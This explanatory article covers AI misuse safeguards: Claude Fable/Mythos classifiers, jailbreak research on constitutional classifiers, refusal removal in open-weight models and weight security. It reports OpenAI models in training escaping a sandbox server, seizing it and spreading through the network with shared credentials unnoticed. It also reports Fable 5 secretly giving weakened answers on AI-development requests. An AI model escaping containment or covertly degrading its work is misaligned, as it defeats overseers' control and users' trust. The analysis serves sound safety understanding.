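# Safeguards on released AI models, control of model weights, and the handling of jailbreaks

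## What safeguards protect and what control of the weights protects

A large language model is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it learns during training. Everything the model can do, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in a web browser, depends on these weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it by training it further.

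Most people who use a leading model never get a copy of its weights. They send requests to a hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company that works with the developer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights from the developer and run them on their own machines.

A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can therefore restrict what the service will do for its users or who may hold the weights. Measures of the first kind are called safeguards. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring, access rules, and classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict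 Claude Fable 5, which had been in public use for three days.

### One model under two names

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and described them as the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, plus additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for vetted organizations that defend critical software.

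Anthropic also announced a third arrangement for a small number of life scientists, which turns off the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones on. So "Fable" and "Mythos" are better understood as settings of one service than as two models.

The pairing has lasted through two upgrades. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) each presented one model with different levels of safeguards. The main change is in how customers get access to Mythos. Organizations can now apply through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, business customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product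 that scans code for vulnerabilities. This doesn't give them general access to the model.

One of Anthropic's tests from June gives a fair idea of how much the safeguards hold back. The company gave its models a collection of crashes in an older version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn one into an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. The test left out some of the browser's usual defenses. Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model generally available until then, did so in 8.8%. Anthropic published no separate figure for Fable 5, saying that its classifiers hand such work to Opus 4.8 and its performance on cyber tasks is therefore nearly identical to that model's. If so, almost the whole gap between 8.8% and 88.4% is ability that is present in Fable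 5's weights but that the safeguards keep out of use.

### The path of a request

Suppose a Fable 5 user asks for help turning a known browser bug into a working attack. As the model processes the request on the server, a probe reads its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes any conversation it flags as suspicious to a second check, a language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

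Fable itself responds to a request that clears these checks, but it may still refuse, because Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as also detecting potentially harmful outputs.

Products handle blocked requests differently. In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place, and a notice tells the user which model replied. The programming interface that software companies use blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though customers can choose to set up a substitute. Version 5.2 works the same way but now has two substitutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 for biology.

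Handing a dangerous request to another model works because the other model is worse at the dangerous part. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is a little too strong, since Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of the Firefox trials. The substitution limits what a flagged user can get, and how safe the result is depends on how little the weaker model can do.

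The safeguards keep checking as a conversation goes on, which matters because serious misuse tends to take many steps. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, a model may take up to 300 turns per attempt. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work before the flag came. These results don't show how well the safeguards work against someone who disguises the task, because nobody tried to evade them in the cyber evaluations that Anthropic charted at launch.

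The last check is slower. At launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable and Mythos traffic, partly so that it could find attacks spread across many requests, each of which might look harmless alone.

### Why a jailbreak exposes what was already there

Nearly every safeguard on that path operates outside the model and leaves its weights unchanged. Refusal training does change the weights, but it seems to affect whether the model complies with harmful requests much more than what it is able to do. For several of its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. Anthropic did not compare this version directly with the finished model, but it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar and relied on that expectation in its risk assessment.

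A jailbreak obtains an answer that the model's weights could already produce. Anthropic reports its cybersecurity results for Mythos with the safeguards off because those results show the most that a jailbreak of Fable could release. Many jailbreaks release far less. A narrow jailbreak works on one task or a few, while a universal one works on most harmful requests in a domain. Some of what a jailbreak releases may also be available elsewhere. When Anthropic reviewed the June report, it got the same results from weaker models.

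If a model never learned a capability, no prompt can bring it out, and a thief who copies the weights does not get it. Version 5.2 is a partial example. Help Net Security reported that during training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models and optimizing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic says the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5, a less capable model, in these skills, and that related abilities such as general coding did not suffer.

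Outside evidence also supports this. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the 5.2 system card, thezvi thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy.

This kind of limit applies to Mythos users as much as Fable users, and it does not depend on a classifier detecting anything. However, it does not remove the skills, which remain at about the level of Opus 5.5, and someone who held the weights could try to improve them with further training.

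One reason not to do the same for hacking and biology is that defenders want the same abilities as attackers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used successive Claude models to find bugs before attackers do, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of version 5.1. If the model had never learned to find vulnerabilities, neither Mozilla nor anyone else would have had that help. Safeguards let a developer choose which customers can use the ability.

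The other reason is that a developer does not fully choose what a model learns. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are used in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Leaving a subject out of training does not guarantee that a model will lack the ability, so a developer has to test for it and then decide whether to restrict its use.

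### Use and possession

Someone who jailbreaks Fable can use a capability that Anthropic meant to withhold, but they do not possess the model. Their requests run on servers that others control, through an account that the provider can close. They also pay the provider's price, which at launch was $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens. They cannot train the model further or remove the classifiers, and the jailbreak may stop working if the next request looks different enough from the last.

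Anthropic can lift safeguards for customers it trusts without giving them the weights. A Glasswing partner using Mythos faces fewer safeguards than a Fable user, but the partner also sends requests to a hosted model and gets answers back.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the probe, the classifier or the 30-day record, because none of these is part of the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the holder can try to undo it with more training. Someone could get the weights through theft or deliberate release. For Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

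| | Safeguards on a hosted model | Control of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Harmful uses of a model that people can otherwise use freely | Running or altering the model outside the developer's control |
| Whom it binds | Users of the service, more or less strictly according to who they are; it does not bind someone with their own copy | Everyone without permission to hold a copy, including ordinary customers and vetted partners |
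| How it fails | A jailbreak gets through, a classifier misses a harmful request, or a vetted user abuses lifted safeguards | Someone steals or leaks the weights, or the developer releases them and later regrets it |
| Whether the failure is reversible | Largely: the provider can block the method, close accounts or suspend the model, but cannot take back answers already given | Hardly at all: nobody can reliably recall every copy |
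| Who can repair it | The provider, for all users of the service at once | The developer can secure the weights against the next theft; only the holder of a copy can change how that copy behaves |

The two controls differ most in the row on reversibility. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user, trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and began restoring the model on July 1. These steps took effect because the weights were on servers where Anthropic could act. If other people had held copies of the weights, Anthropic could still have trained the classifier, but they would not have had to run it.

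A jailbreak can do harm even if the provider later fixes it. If a jailbroken model writes a working exploit, the attacker keeps the exploit after the fix. A short period of use can be enough for serious damage, and the fix protects only against later attempts.

Through distillation, someone who can only use a model can train another model that has some of its abilities. The distiller collects the first model's answers in bulk and trains the second model on them. The distiller does not get the original weights, but does hold the new model's weights, and the original's safeguards do not come with them. Anthropic says distillation is often done on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. This is why Fable's classifiers look for distillation attempts as well as for hacking and biology. According to Anthropic, the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected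 by 90% to 99%.

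## Setting the safeguards on a hosted model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can inspect every request, but it must still decide which to block. Anthropic uses several layers of safeguards for Fable 5 because it does not expect any single one to be enough. Most of them also burden legitimate users, and much of the argument over Fable 5 has been about how much of that burden is justified.

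### Refusal training

Refusal training can turn away someone who asks openly, but it is much weaker against someone who disguises the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic with a large set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone, and adding classifiers raised the share blocked to more than 95%. The researchers had kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so the 14% shows how little refusal training adds when someone is working to get around it, not how Claude treats ordinary harmful requests.

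### How the classifiers developed

To build their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for both kinds of content, and the researchers created more versions by paraphrasing them, translating them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles.

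They trained two classifiers on the results, one to read the user's request and one to read the model's answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got it to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

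The researchers cared most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice cannot fill in the missing ones. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. As an illustration, if each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

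The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's wider set of topics, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. The human attackers had not targeted the improved classifiers.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited the fact that each classifier checked only half of the exchange. Some answers look harmless without the request. The Anthropic team therefore trained one classifier to check the request and answer together, which worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

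They reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages, the design that Fable 5's safeguards later followed. The lightweight first stage can be oversensitive, since a flag leads only to a second check. In the final version, this stage is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system adds the probe's score, weighted 0.55, to the classifier's score, weighted 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

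| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

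A jailbreak counts as "serious" here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight in that much detail.

The cost clearly fell by a large amount. The ranking by robustness is less certain, because the last three rows are based on two, five and one discoveries, and the researchers changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between tests. A bounty program also does not attract every kind of attacker. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

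Getting past a classifier can also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion methods on a graduate-level science test, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

According to Anthropic's system card, the company trained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks from its automated testers, giving extra weight to long autonomous tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. The low refusal rates in the table come from classifiers aimed at weapons of mass destruction, which few people ask about. These rates don't carry over to Fable 5, whose classifiers also cover work that programmers and biologists do every day.

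### After the classifier

Falling back to a weaker model makes a mistaken block less disruptive. A student whose harmless biology question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from an Opus model, so Anthropic can use a stricter classifier than it could if it refused every blocked request. Fallback doesn't help when the classifier misses a request, because Fable then answers it. The developer also has to check each new fallback model for the dangerous ability, because the weaker models keep getting stronger.

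A later review of traffic can reveal attacks spread over many requests, as well as accounts that keep testing the limits. The provider can then close those accounts and use what it learned to improve the classifiers. But the review comes after the model has answered, and it needs a record of what customers typed, which many companies do not want a supplier to keep.

Anthropic proposes storing the record in the customer's own cloud infrastructure and running automated monitoring there. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that this system was in private testing with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Until they adopt it, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, which presumably leaves little to review later.

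### The same words from different people

Suppose someone asks how to get from an ordinary employee's account on a company network to an administrator's. A consultant hired to test the company's defenses might ask this, and so might an intruder with a stolen password. The model has access only to the conversation, so it cannot check a contract or call an employer, and anyone can claim to have permission.

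Dual-use requests are difficult to handle because they could serve either good or harmful ends. They are common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. People who want to do harm can present their work as research of this kind.

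Better classifiers can learn to separate similar requests that differ in some detail. But if a consultant and an intruder send identical text, a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them the same way.

With verified access, an organization provides information missing from the conversation by showing Anthropic who it is and what it does, and Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for its accounts. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic directed people doing dual-use security work to the Cyber Verification Program to use Opus 4.8. The program later became a way to get access to Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology work.

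Verification establishes who the customer is, but not the purpose of each request. A dishonest employee at an approved company would pass, as would someone who had stolen an employee's login, so the provider still has to monitor verified accounts. Verification may also exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned to public use in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests by how much answering them would help attackers compared with defenders.

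| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data off a victim's devices | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it; writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
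| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction out of caution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code; debugging; installing patches; responding to an attack; taking malware apart to study it | Allow it; any block is probably a false alarm |

Defenders also do some of the work in the prohibited category. For example, security teams regularly practice evading antivirus software to see whether their own systems would detect it. Anthropic still prohibits this because the potential harm is high and the technique is common in real attacks.

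The line between the two dual-use categories is harder to apply because it divides vulnerability finding according to what other models can do. Anthropic would like Fable to help defenders find and fix flaws that many models can find, since attackers could find those without Fable, but it wants requests blocked when only Fable can find the flaw. Nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it, so a classifier has to guess from the request and the code. The right answer can also change when a competitor releases a better model.

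In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that its safeguards would now allow vulnerability discovery but otherwise aimed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before. Developing an exploit for a discovered flaw was still not allowed.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, and many that are probably harmless are blocked. It calls these blocked harmless requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

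A stricter classifier setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the benign ones misses 50 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 9,990 benign ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the benign ones, so it misses 10 and wrongly blocks 49,950.

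The stricter setting stops 40 more harmful requests and adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Even at the looser setting, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare.

The stricter setting is not worth using if the 40 requests are for hacking tips that anyone can find online, but it probably is if one of them could help someone make a dangerous virus, especially when wrongly blocked users still get an answer from a weaker model.

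The example leaves out that an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, the chance would be 18%. One person's attempts are not really independent, but the effect of repetition is why a provider should investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier as well as block each request.

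A wide margin also makes weak jailbreaks somewhat less harmful. Someone who gets just past the boundary reaches requests that Anthropic was blocking only out of caution, not the dangerous ones. Anthropic classified the bypass described in Amazon's June report as this kind, but the classifier it added in response further increased the amount of routine coding and debugging that gets flagged.

Anthropic set the widest margin for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it had not yet trained a classifier that could reliably separate out the dangerous ones. In a small trial in June by an independent author, seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from an academic test, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none in mathematics,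 philosophy or econometrics. With 15 questions per subject, the difference between the two biology results means little, but the overall pattern fits Anthropic's account.

In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to refine them. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about lab results or studying for an exam benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

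Fable 5.1 also produced 60% fewer false positives on cybersecurity requests than before, according to Anthropic, partly because the company changed its rules to allow vulnerability discovery, which it used to block.

Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks overall than 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These percentages can't be combined with those for 5.1 to get a total reduction, because the 5.1 figures count only false positives.

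A developer can always reduce blocks by raising the threshold, but the classifiers will then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and users have benefited without a loss of safety. Readers cannot confirm this from the number of blocks alone, since it would also fall if the classifiers had simply become more lenient.

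### Limits that users were not told about

All of these safeguards let users know when they have been applied. At launch, Fable 5 also had one that did not.

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other companies' work on powerful AI systems that might lack comparable safeguards. It therefore restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to these requests, without notice, rather than handing them to Opus 4.8.

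According to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included altering the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the description of the limits took up one paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested on social media within hours of the release.

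Some of them objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that a company could quietly withdraw a tool he used for his work. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

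Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologized. It had a practical reason for hiding the limits. In a statement quoted in LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Attackers who see a block know their attempt has failed, which makes the safeguard easier to get around, so the classifier has to cover a wider range of requests to compensate.

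That trade-off is real, but a hidden limit also does harm that the 0.03% doesn't measure. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it is the best Fable can produce or Anthropic weakened it. People whose work the limits never affected have the same doubt, because they can't confirm that they were unaffected. With a visible fallback, a user who is wrongly blocked at least knows to look elsewhere or complain.

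By June 11, Anthropic had changed the system card to describe a safeguard that sends such requests to an Opus model. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, because the restriction on AI development remained. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Keeping the model back

If no safeguard setting seems good enough, a developer can decline to release the model publicly. Anthropic did this with its first Mythos-class model, which it gave to only a handful of organizations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Axios noted that the public release of Fable 5 came less than three months after that decision.

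The release was possible partly because the classifiers were better and partly because Anthropic was willing to block a great deal. For biology, Anthropic said waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It chose to release the model with a very broad classifier and narrow it later.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also argued that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends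 on its safeguards and how the developer tests them.

The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this delay from the release pause. The delay moves the start of early training from November to January. The pause applies to models that Anthropic would otherwise offer to the public, and it lasts until the classifiers improve. Fable 5.2, which came out earlier in November, stayed available.

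Other developers have held models back for different reasons. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The concern was unauthorized behavior by the model itself, which a filter on users' requests would not necessarily prevent.

A pause stops the public from jailbreaking a model, but it also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well, and it does not affect what competitors release. Amodei wrote that such delays had been costly. Some risks also remain during a pause. Anthropic's own staff may still use the model, and for one frontier model the company limited that use too while it strengthened its monitoring. The weights exist from the moment of training, so they could be stolen even if no one outside the company can use the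 model. Anthropic is using part of the six-week training delay to set up computing systems that protect the weights better against theft.

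## Keeping control of the weights

A model's weights are stored as files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. An outsider may break into the developer's network and take a copy, or an employee or contractor may take one using the access they have for their job. A cloud company that runs the model for the developer also holds a copy, so the developer depends on that company's security and staff too. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, so anyone can download them.

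### Guarding against theft

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study focused on weights because they hold the results of everything a developer spends on data, algorithms and computing power. It identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists nine categories of attack, including running unauthorized code on the developer's machines and misusing existing credentials. Misused credentials are hard to spot because the logs record the thief's activity under a staff member's name.

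The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to let very few people and programs read the files that hold them. Most employees only need to send requests to the model, which they can do without opening those files. The developer can also encrypt the files, keep few copies, and require a second person's approval before anyone reads or moves one.

Processors can't run a model while its weights are encrypted, so hardware isolation protects the weights once they are decrypted. The developer keeps the machines that run the model separate from the ordinary office network, and some processors can decrypt the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect.

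Limits on outgoing data work because weights are big. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If the machines holding a model of that size could send out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 18 days to copy all of it, and the defenders would have that long to notice. A typical answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text, so a limit can slow a thief a great deal without slowing the service much.

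Insiders are harder to stop than outside attackers because the people who improve a model have to work with its weights. Background checks, file access logs and two-person authorization help, but applying them strictly to every experiment would slow a developer's research.

In December 2025, OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring among its protections, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats*. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that OpenAI's own models got past some of its controls the following spring. In May 2026, models in training bypassed a server meant to cut them off from most of the internet. In June, they took control of the server. After OpenAI wiped and repaired it, they broke in again within days and spread through the company's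 network, sharing credentials. OpenAI's staff were unaware of the models' activity for most of two months.

The models were looking for the answers to a test, but someone trying to steal weights would need much the same things: access to the internal network, working credentials and a route out.

### From security levels to current commitments

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to how strong an attacker the developer can hold off. In *Security*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker described SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against organized cybercriminals or insiders, and SL5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Companies don't publish their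 levels, so this is an informed guess.

When RAND wrote its report, it considered SL5, the highest security level, out of reach without help from national security agencies. There is now a first draft of requirements for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart", but is not guaranteed to thwart, top-priority operations by the most capable states.

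Anthropic has loosened its commitments at the top of this scale. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it committed to stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, for models that passed certain levels of capability. It also committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made some commitments depend on what other companies do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives security at RAND's higher levels as an example.

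According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the existing protections still apply to all of Anthropic's models and must now cover insiders, while SL4 appears as a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still separates industry-wide recommendations from the company's own roadmap.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that takes costly precautions alone might fall behind less careful ones. This reasoning has some merit for theft in particular, since a state that finds one company's weights too hard to steal can try to steal a similar model from a rival. Still, Anthropic's firm commitments therefore fall short of what it thinks the industry needs.

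### What a holder of the weights can do

Refusal training is the provider's only safeguard that comes with a copy of the weights, because its classifiers stay on its servers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public body that tests leading models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

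GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how cheaply a released model's refusals can be weakened. Anthropic's researchers made a copy with weakened refusals using about 2,200 hours of processor time, for about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two collections of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The altered copy did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. Most people would not need to spend the $4,400, because several developers published their own altered versions within days of the launch, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

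GLM-5.3's refusals were weak even before it was altered. It refused an openly malicious request, but two simple prompting techniques got it to engage 64% and 92% of the time, and the altered copy always engaged. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights.

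Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, but other testers found similar weaknesses. The security company Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 on any of its offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), UK AISI's counterpart, examined the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

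### Why a release is final

A developer that finds a serious flaw after publishing a model's weights can only offer a better version and ask people to switch. Anyone can keep the old copy, and people who want to misuse the model have the most reason to keep it.

Widely downloaded weights are hard to recall. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from a single website, according to Technically. Many of those were surely repeat downloads, but there is no list of who has a copy. Licenses don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the license prohibited it. Export rules can prevent a later release, but they cannot retrieve a file that is already abroad.

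### Safeguards meant to survive release

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the classifiers and weaken the refusals, so some researchers have tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

A team from the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI tried this for biological threats in 2025. They used keyword lists and a classifier to find relevant text, removed about 8–9% of the training data, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests of common sense and science. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, the filtering remained effective through 10,000 training steps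 and more than 300 million tokens, and was over ten times more effective than earlier methods.

That is a strong result against an amateur. It is weaker evidence of protection against a state or a large company, which could do far more retraining, since developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a request, so a user who has the right papers could include them. And a very capable model may work out some of the information that was filtered out, as the Mythos-class models' success with virus shells suggests.

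Moonshot tried something similar to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice exercises but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model still did better than its predecessor.

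So the filtering lowered the model's score by about a tenth, and general progress more than made up for that. One likely explanation for the limited effect is that breaking software takes much the same understanding of code as writing it, whereas a general-purpose model can do without most of virology. The 81.0% score also applies only to the model as Moonshot built it, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability with an open release.

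### Fine-tuning and distillation

Customers can get some of the abilities that come with holding a model's weights without receiving the weights themselves. In fine-tuning on the provider's servers, for example, the customer supplies examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the altered copy.

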